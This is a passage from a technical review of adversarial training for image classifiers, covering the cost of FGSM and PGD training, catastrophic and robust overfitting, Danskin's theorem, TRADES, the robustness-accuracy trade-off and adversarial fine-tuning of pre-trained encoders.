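Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed fine-tuning with and without the search. They used a Swin transformer, an image encoder that cuts the picture into patches and relates nearby patches to each other. They trained it for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data, on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. On one A100 graphics processor, full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours without an attack and 13.50 hours with PGD-7. Linear probing took 0.71 hours without an attack and 11.98 hours with PGD-7.

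Linear probing trains only the small head, but it saves little computation in adversarial training because each attack step must still carry the gradient back through the whole network to the pixels. An ordinary training step on the whole network runs the image forward, carries the gradient back through the layers, and computes the gradient for each weight. As a rule of thumb, these three operations each take about the same amount of computation, counted here as one unit. An attack step needs only the first two, so the seven steps of PGD-7 add 14 units to every training step, whether or not the weights are frozen.

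| Training | Units per step | Hours predicted from the first row | Hours measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no attack | 3 | – | 2.26 |
| Full fine-tuning, FGSM | 5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, PGD-7 | 17 | 12.8 | 13.50 |
| Linear probing, no attack | 1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Linear probing, FGSM | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Linear probing, PGD-7 | 15 | 11.3 | 11.98 |

Freezing the encoder removes 2 of the 3 units of computation in ordinary training, but only 2 of the 17 with PGD-7. An ordinary linear probe can also compute each embedding once and store it, but adversarial training cannot, because the perturbation depends on the current head and so the image changes every time.

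The same count also fits the training times of a different model. In *Blacksmith*, Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer, the patch-based design that Swin builds on, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. Training took 14,315 seconds with FGSM, 19,921 with PGD-2 and 63,649 with PGD-10, a ratio of 1:1.4:4.4. The count predicts 1:1.4:4.6.

The way to save time, then, is to take fewer attack steps.

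### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training from random weights often works at first and then fails abruptly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (*Fast is better than free*, 2020) described reasonably robust networks whose accuracy under PGD quickly fell to 0%, and named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a typical case, in which a small convolutional network was trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 13, its accuracy under PGD-10 dropped suddenly, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and the test images. The network had overfitted to the attack rather than memorised its training images, since its resistance to FGSM carried over to new images. The same thing happened with another one-step attack.

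A network can learn to resist FGSM and nothing else because FGSM tries only one corner of the cube per image, and training lowers the loss at that corner. The network can lower it by becoming robust, or by bending the loss so that the gradient at the original image points to a harmless corner, as in the case where the loss peaks at the third level and has fallen again by the eighth. FGSM jumps over the peak, whereas PGD with small steps stops close to it. The training examples are then no longer usefully adversarial, and the training loss can be low without robustness. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the size of the input gradient jumped about sixfold at the moment of collapse, so the loss had become much steeper around the images.

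The simplest remedy is early stopping. Wong and colleagues periodically ran PGD on a training batch and ended training when accuracy under this attack dropped. This keeps the robustness the network had reached by then, which may not be much if the collapse comes early.

Their other remedy was a random start. It draws a random perturbation $\eta$ from the ball, computes the gradient at $x+\eta$, takes a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ and clips the result to the ball. At a radius of 8 levels the step is 10 levels, so a pixel that starts at −5 and moves up ends at +5, and one that starts at +3 ends at +8. About three eighths of the pixels finish inside the limits instead of on them, so the network no longer trains only on corners of the ball.

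A random start may only delay the problem. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed around epoch 30, and training with a random start collapsed around epoch 180. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes a later variant called N-FGSM, which typically draws the noise from a ball twice as wide, takes a step of $\varepsilon$ and omits the projection. N-FGSM retains some robustness at larger radii without additional computation.

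GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, goes after the failing approximation directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big),$$

which is zero when the gradient points the same way at the image and at a random point nearby. If the direction hardly changes within the ball, one step along it is a good attack. The penalty needs another gradient computation, which cancels part of the time saved.

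Li and colleagues compared remedies on one small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 82.6% | 51.9% | 48.2% |
| FGSM, random start | 86.3% | 45.4% | 41.0% |
| FGSM, GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| FGSM, 30% of pixels blanked when computing the gradient | 82.4% | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| FGSM, wider spacing between filters in the first layer | 83.1% | 47.2% | 44.4% |

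All four remedies prevented the collapse here, but all four networks were still less robust than the one trained with PGD-10. The remedies are very different from each other.

 

Even the randomness was unnecessary. When Li and colleagues gave each image one fixed noise pattern throughout training, the network still had 45.2% accuracy under PGD-50, almost the same as with fresh noise every time.

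### Weight drift

Most of these remedies change the attack or the loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked at the weights instead. Pan trained a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every 100 batches the program saved the current weights $w$ and a running average of them, which it updated after each batch:

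$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w.$$

The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. In the run that Pan followed most closely, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD-10 direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so by then the FGSM attack used in training no longer moved inputs in a useful direction. The averaged weights stayed at 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout.

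Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the whole path. On the paths to collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped by 69 to 77% of its starting value. On this account, the training loss barely changes as the weights drift, so training does not correct the drift.

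The measurements are convincing, but they also fit the older explanation, since a training loss computed from a broken attack will stay flat while robustness disappears. Pan also concedes that in plain FGSM training the drift has a steady bias, which eventually shifts the average. A flat loss doesn't explain what pushes the weights in that direction. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a rival account that likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input.

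The practical proposal is to measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, and to reset the model to its averaged weights if accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value. A threshold of 8 separates healthy runs, which never dipped by more than 6.5 points, from collapsing runs, which dipped by at least 9.6 at the first bad epoch. One run finished at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack with this threshold, but at 7.94% with a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset an epoch too late.

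The reset works when added to a stronger one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, but not with plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34%. Two of four runs of the stronger method collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, against 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights, and took roughly half the training time. However, only one of those four runs triggered a reset, and Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

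In Pan's data, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse, so monitoring a run with a weak multi-step attack can miss the failure completely.

### One-step training in fine-tuning

All of these collapses happened in training from random weights. Zhao and Bagchi found that fine-tuning is much less prone to collapse. They fine-tuned a Swin transformer and a plain vision transformer on five image datasets, with four choices of which weights to update, and compared plain FGSM with PGD-7. Neither model collapsed at 8/255. They report results at 4/255 only for the Swin transformer, which did not collapse there either.

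On the Swin transformer, FGSM lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by an average of 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher, and training took about a quarter of the time. On the plain vision transformer, robust accuracy was 1.85 points lower at 8/255. These figures come from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy, which could hide a later collapse, but the training curves on Caltech256 show no collapse at these radii. Under AutoAttack, run on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, the average gaps were 0.5 points or less.

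The remedies for catastrophic overfitting did not improve robust accuracy here. On Caltech256 at 8/255, average robust accuracy was 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with a random start and 53.68% with GradAlign, which took 51% longer.

With full fine-tuning, FGSM training began to collapse at a perturbation radius of 12/255, and at 16/255 its best robust accuracy was 24.45%, against 34.45% with PGD-7. Linear probing never collapsed, even at 32/255, perhaps because the frozen encoder limits how curved the loss can become. At that radius FGSM still reached only 5.01% robust accuracy, against 10.88% with PGD-7, because a single large step is a weaker attack than several smaller ones.

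Both starting models had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. This probably matters a good deal, because in a robust network the loss tends to be smoother around each image, and one step works well when the loss is smooth.

The comparison with training from scratch also changes both the architecture and the pre-training. Zhao and Bagchi's example of a collapse from random weights is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because training a transformer from scratch required too much compute. Some transformers resist collapse without any pre-training. Li and colleagues trained a compact one from random weights with plain FGSM, and it stayed stable at 8/255 and even at 16/255. In *SORA* (2026), a small vision transformer trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 scored 25.41% under FGSM and 25.39% under PGD-10, so it showed no sign of overfitting to the one-step attack, though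 it was not very accurate.

Training is less reliable with larger transformers. In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained nineteen transformers on ImageNet with perturbations limited to only 2/255, using one step from a random start. Some of the large models became unstable, and their accuracy occasionally dropped to zero in repeated runs. The large Swin model trained steadily. Zhao and Bagchi's main model belongs to the same family, so part of the stability they found may come from the architecture.

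### Ordinary starting models

Most public encoders have had only ordinary pre-training, and there is less evidence about them, though at 4/255 it is fairly reassuring. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) gave a series of convolutional networks with ordinary ImageNet training 16 epochs each of one-step adversarial training. None of the networks collapsed, and their robust accuracy ranged from 27.4% to 37.9% under the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack. The series has no matching runs with more attack steps, so it is unknown how much robustness is lost by using only one.

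Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, used two attack steps at the same radius, also starting from ordinary weights. Their ConvNeXt-T reached a robust accuracy of 41.6%, compared with 37.9% in the one-step series. But they trained it for 50 epochs instead of 16, which could account for some or all of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much robust accuracy is lost by using a single step.

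FGSM does worse at 8/255. Salmani and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tested it with a 30-step PGD attack. Over three runs, robust accuracy averaged 9.93% when fine-tuning used FGSM and 43.51% when it used PGD-2. The standard deviation of the FGSM runs was 14.05 points, which is what two runs at zero and one near 30% would give. Adding a random start to FGSM raised the average to 43.23% at 8/255, but the average was only 8.87% at 10/255.

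Salmani and colleagues don't state which weights they started from. The model must have had some pre-training, because it reached 90% clean accuracy after 30 epochs of PGD-2 training, whereas when Zhao and Bagchi adversarially trained a transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, its training accuracy was barely 26% after 40 epochs. If the pre-training was ordinary, the contrast with Zhao and Bagchi's stable runs at the same radius suggests that robust starting weights prevent the collapse. None of these studies settles the matter, because none varies the starting weights while keeping the architecture, data and radius the same.

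When an ordinary encoder is fine-tuned, one-step training looks fairly safe from collapse at a radius of 4/255 but risky at 8/255. Checking accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images after every epoch takes little compute and would catch most collapses. PGD-2 is a sensible fallback because, in Salmani and colleagues' runs, it took only 39% longer than FGSM and stayed stable at every radius up to 14/255.

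## The outer minimisation and its limits

After the attack has perturbed every image in a batch, training treats the perturbed images as ordinary data and takes one gradient step on the weights. That step takes little compute and is easy to program, but its mathematical justification is weaker than it looks.

### The training loop

Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, sets out the loop in much this form. With PGD as the attack, it runs:

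```
start with weights θ
for each batch of m labelled images (x_i, y_i):
    for each image i in the batch:
        δ_i ← perturbation found by PGD-k from a random start, with θ held fixed
    g ← average over i of the gradient of L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i) in the weights,
        holding each δ_i fixed
    θ ← θ − (learning rate) · g
```

Holding each $\delta_i$ fixed is suspect because it ignores that $\delta_i$ depends on $\theta$. With slightly different weights, the attack would have ended at a different perturbation.

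### Danskin's theorem

Write $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ for the worst-case loss on one example. If the worst perturbation $\delta^*$ changes smoothly with the weights, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) + \Big(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The loop computes only the first term. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the second term is zero. At the maximum, a pixel strictly inside its limits has zero gradient, because otherwise moving it would raise the loss. A pixel with a nonzero gradient sits at its limit and stays there when the weights change slightly.

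Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, also covers perturbations that jump as the weights change. It requires that $S$ is closed and bounded, that the loss is differentiable in the weights for every $\delta$, and that this gradient is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. The slope of $\phi$ in a direction $h$ is then

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

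where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that reaches the maximum. If there is only one, $\nabla\phi(\theta)$ is simply the weight gradient at that perturbation. Without this result, a program would have to differentiate through all $k$ attack steps, storing each one and computing second derivatives.

We can check this on the linear classifier worked by hand earlier. With $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, $x=(1,0.5,0.2)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacked input is $(0.9, 0.6, 0.1)$ and its margin is 1.25. Holding that input fixed gives a weight gradient of $-0.223\times(0.9, 0.6, 0.1)$. Differentiating the exact worst-case loss, including its $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ term, gives $-0.223\times(1-0.1,\ 0.5+0.1,\ 0.2-0.1)$, which is the same vector.

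### Where the theorem fails

Most image networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires a true maximiser. At any other point, the computed gradient can be zero, which stalls training.

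PGD finds only local maxima, so Mądry and colleagues applied the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. By their argument, a weight update reduces the loss at the perturbation PGD found, but the loss may rise elsewhere in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact attack, and relies on the fact that training works in practice.

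When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, stepping against the weight gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this happens at every learning rate. The example contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues derived from the theorem, that the step lowers the worst-case loss for any maximiser whose weight gradient is nonzero.

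Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, teaches the point with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\theta\delta$, where $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, and at $\theta=0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, and a step against it moves $\theta$ below zero, where $|\theta|$ is larger. The corollary's proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and assumed that it falls in the opposite direction, but at $\theta=0$ it rises in both directions.

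No step could have reduced the worst-case loss in that example, because $\theta=0$ is already the minimum. With a second weight, a gradient step can increase the worst-case loss even when another step would reduce it. Let the loss be $2\delta\theta_1+\theta_2$, so that the worst case is $2|\theta_1|+\theta_2$, and start at $(0,0)$. Lowering $\theta_2$ alone would reduce the worst-case loss. But if the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is $(2,1)$, and a step of size $\alpha$ leads to $(-2\alpha,-\alpha)$, where the worst-case loss has risen from 0 to $3\alpha$.

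Exact ties are presumably rare in a real network, but near-ties cause a similar problem. At $(0.001, 0)$ the only maximiser is $\delta=1$ and the corollary holds, but any step with $\alpha$ above about 0.0013 still raises the loss. Near-ties also look common. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows, as Mądry and colleagues had found, that attacks from different random starts end far apart with similar losses.

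Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several adversarial examples for the same input and searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). In the two-weight example, averaging the gradients for $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ gives $(0,1)$, the right direction. On CIFAR-10, networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales features using batch statistics) gained robustness faster early in training with DDi than with PGD. PGD still did better on the more usual networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

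A second step in the toy example suggests part of the answer. At $(-2\alpha,-\alpha)$ the attack returns $\delta=-1$, the gradient is $(-2,1)$, and the next step leads to $(0,-2\alpha)$. The worst-case loss is now $2\alpha$ below its starting value. The loss can rise on individual steps and still fall overall, which is normal for gradient methods on convex functions with kinks. For losses that are convex in the weights, a version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) guarantees that the gradient at any maximiser is valid for such methods. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but Mądry and colleagues did see the adversarial training loss fall steadily, and Cevher himself concludes that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

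In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that training may never converge, even for a linear classifier, if the attacker and classifier take turns playing their best response to the other's last move. This can happen even though the game between them has a unique pure equilibrium in which the classifier is robust. The usual training loop takes one small step instead of refitting the classifier completely, so the proof is a reason for caution about alternating updates more than a description of standard practice.

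### Why robust networks need more capacity

Optimisation can only find a robust classifier if the network can represent one. Mądry and colleagues draw two classes of points that a straight line separates. They then draw a square around each point to represent its epsilon ball, and the line cuts through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend much more, so the network must be able to represent more complicated functions.

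"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports MNIST experiments on how network size affects adversarial training, starting with a network with two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks that could learn the digits accurately with ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD at a radius of 0.3.

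Giving all ten classes equal probability can be a reasonable solution to the min-max problem. A network that does this has a loss of $\log 10$, about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. If every useful classifier that the small network can represent has a worst-case loss above 2.3, the uniform prediction is the better solution to the min-max problem, even though it is useless for classification.

On CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide:

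| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Standard | PGD-7 | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. Some of the clean accuracy that the standard network lost under adversarial training was therefore due to its limited capacity rather than to robustness itself.

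### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

The wide network still lost about eight points of clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data for which some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited model capacity and training data.

Their data resemble the earlier example of 10,000 weak hints, with one strong hint added. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The first feature equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features equals $\mu y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. As before, averaging the weak features works well only without an attack. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\mu=0.03$, its accuracy falls from above 99% to below 1% if the attacker can move every value by $2\mu$, which is enough to change each weak feature's mean from $\mu y$ to $-\mu y$. Using only the first feature gives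 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a data distribution on which they proved that no classifier can maximise both clean and robust accuracy. If a classifier's clean error on this distribution is $e$, its robust accuracy is at most $19e$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The 19 arises because the attacker can make examples from different classes look the same. When the attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose first feature is right, it looks just like a clean example of the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong. The attacked examples make up 95% of the data and the clean ones they resemble make up 5%, a ratio of 19 to 1.

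In practice, adversarially trained networks seem to discard weak evidence. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier used even weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each of which did little more than threshold the brightness of single pixels. When they built such features in by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled the network on every test image.

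The theorem doesn't establish that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs, because it assumes an attacker strong enough to reverse what most of the features indicate. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which the label alternates along a line in intervals of width $\varepsilon$. The perfect classifier there has 0% clean error and 100% robust error, but only because the attacker can move any point into an interval where the other label is correct. A change of 8/255 to a photograph of a cat doesn't change the correct label, since people still see a cat.

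Tsipras and colleagues anticipate the argument that human vision shows a classifier can be both accurate and robust. They point out that people score below machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models exploit brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, a model that currently depends on such features will lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them. This seems right to me about today's networks, but it leaves open how small the loss could become.

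Limiting the attacker also loosens the theorem's bound. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) uses the same data but does not let the attacker change some of the features. The bound has the same form, but a higher probability replaces 0.95. At 0.99 the multiplier would be 99, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy could have up to 99% robust accuracy. This helps only where an attacker really cannot change those features.

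### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues turned the conflict into a setting that the user can adjust. They split robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that some allowed perturbation would push across the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a separate loss term for each. In the form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives, the loss on one example is

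$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two such lists agree and grows as they differ. Zhang and colleagues write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.

If the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, and a single wrong class takes the rest, the first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. The total is then 0.42 with $\beta=1$ and 1.97 with $\beta=6$. A very large $\beta$ favours a network that gives the same output for every image.

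The attack in TRADES maximises the divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images, without using the label. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero, and the attack has to start by adding a little random noise.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255):

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
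|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3, while going from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, clean accuracy falls by only 0.25 points over the whole range, so how severely the two conflict depends heavily on the data.

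The second term needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff* combines TRADES with self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra images for the robust model to learn from. Some methods for pre-trained encoders apply a related idea by penalising changes to the embeddings of clean images.

With a wide network and $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network, though most of that lead turned out to have a simpler explanation.

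### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that adversarially trained networks get worse on test data if training continues too long, whereas ordinary networks usually keep improving or at least do no worse. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then declined while the robust training loss kept falling. The paper calls this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and happens even when training uses a multi-step attack.

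| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result is the least precise because its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine points over the last five epochs.

The remedy is early stopping, which means measuring robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keeping the best weights. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES themselves, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%, so TRADES had depended on early stopping too. Both comparisons used the test set to choose the best weights, which inflates the absolute figures,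 a problem that a separate validation set avoids.

Rice and colleagues tried many alternatives to early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves that still declined, and changing the size of the network didn't prevent the problem. Penalising the weights, blanking out parts of images and blending pairs of images did no better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled data could do better than early stopping at selected epochs, but test accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next.

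Weight averaging, which Pan used against catastrophic overfitting, is also a common remedy for robust overfitting. The average smooths out step-to-step noise, but it eventually follows a lasting drift. Pan's average covers about the last 2,000 updates, or roughly five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, while robust overfitting can continue for dozens of epochs. Training with averaging at that rate therefore still needs a stopping rule.

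Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the min-max objective itself. An attacker wants a wrong answer, but the inner problem maximises cross-entropy loss, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Cevher's slides give an example with four classes, of which the first is correct. Probabilities of (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0) give a wrong answer with a loss of 0.71, while (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) give a right answer with a loss of 1.35. An attack that maximises the loss selects the second set, which leaves the answer correct.

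For each wrong class, their method, BETA, looks for the perturbation that raises that class furthest above the correct one. It keeps the most harmful of these perturbations and updates the weights with the usual cross-entropy loss. In Cevher's CIFAR-10 results, accuracy under PGD-40 fell from a best of 45.9% to 39.5% at the end of training with PGD-10, but only from 45.2% to 45.0% with ten-step BETA. BETA roughly matched early-stopped PGD without stopping early, but it has to run a search for every wrong class. The size of the benefit also depends on the attack used for testing. Under APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, the PGD-trained network fell only from 44.4% to 42.6%.

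Researchers still don't agree on the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists explanations based on noisy labels and the losses of individual examples, and adds one based on the features the network learns for each class. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls robust generalisation a persistent challenge, and cites further work on training dynamics, how much labelled data robust learning needs, and the complexity of the functions a robust network must represent.

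In the 2025 comparison on CIFAR-10, robust overfitting was severe at a radius of 8/255 and much milder at 2/255, a radius often used for CLIP. The problem may also matter less when training starts from pre-trained weights, since it was negligible in one fine-tuning study.

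## Starting from pre-trained weights instead of random ones

Adversarial fine-tuning keeps the min-max objective and changes only where the weights start. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, split the weights into those of the encoder, $\theta_e$, and those of the head, $\theta_h$. In that notation the problem is

$$\min_{\theta_e,\,\theta_h}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{task}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta_e,\theta_h,x+\delta,y)\Big], \qquad \text{starting from } \theta_e=\theta_e^{\text{pre}}.$$

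The pairs $(x,y)$ come from the new task, which often has far fewer labelled examples than the encoder saw in pre-training. The head is new and usually starts from random weights.

### What the starting point changes

Starting from pre-trained weights doesn't change the attack, the weight update, or the loss function. A linear classifier's worst-case loss is convex, so training can reach the same minimum from any starting weights, and a good start could only save time. A deep network's loss, however, has many low regions, and a short run tends to end in one near its starting weights.

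Fine-tuning runs can be very short. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019), standard adversarial training ran for 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1, while fine-tuning took 5 epochs at 0.001. The learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs is 2,000 times smaller for fine-tuning, so the weights can't move nearly as far from their starting values.

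That restraint is useful because the loss does not reward preserving what the encoder learned in pre-training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three adversarially pre-trained encoders on unperturbed images. Clean accuracy was 93 to 95%, but robust accuracy was 0.00% for all three. Adversarial fine-tuning can also erase abilities, such as CLIP's ability to recognise classes missing from the fine-tuning data.

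### Why robust learning needs more data

The main theoretical reason to expect a benefit from pre-training is that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) started from the observation that their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network could withstand attacks on practically all of its training images but on only 47% of test images. Capacity and optimisation were evidently good enough to fit the training set robustly, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new images.

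They then proved that such a gap can arise even in a very simple problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each input is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \text{noise},$$

where $\theta^*$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers that the learner doesn't know. Suppose every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, there are 10,000 entries, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 5. From a single labelled example, the learner can use $w = yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. On new inputs the margin has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

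An attacker who moves every value by 0.25 lowers the margin by $0.25\,\|w\|_1$, as with the linear classifier earlier. Each weight is a true value of ±1 plus noise five times as large, so $\|w\|_1$ is about 40,700 and the attack removes about 10,200 from the margin. Accuracy drops to roughly one half. The noise in the weights mostly cancels out on clean inputs, but under attack every weight lowers the margin in proportion to its absolute value, noise included.

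Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attack removes only about 5,400 and robust accuracy rises above 99%. With a million values and a noise level of 16, one example still gives nearly perfect clean accuracy, but robust accuracy at the same radius passes 99% only with about 16 examples.

Schmidt and colleagues' general result for this kind of data, with noise that grows as $d^{1/4}$, is that the number of examples $n$ needed for robustness satisfies

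$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$, over a range of radii up to 1/4. Below the lower limit, no learning algorithm of any kind can do noticeably better than guessing under attack.

But the amount of extra data needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its class only slightly more often than chance. Rounding each value to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding a layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of training digits a robust network needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

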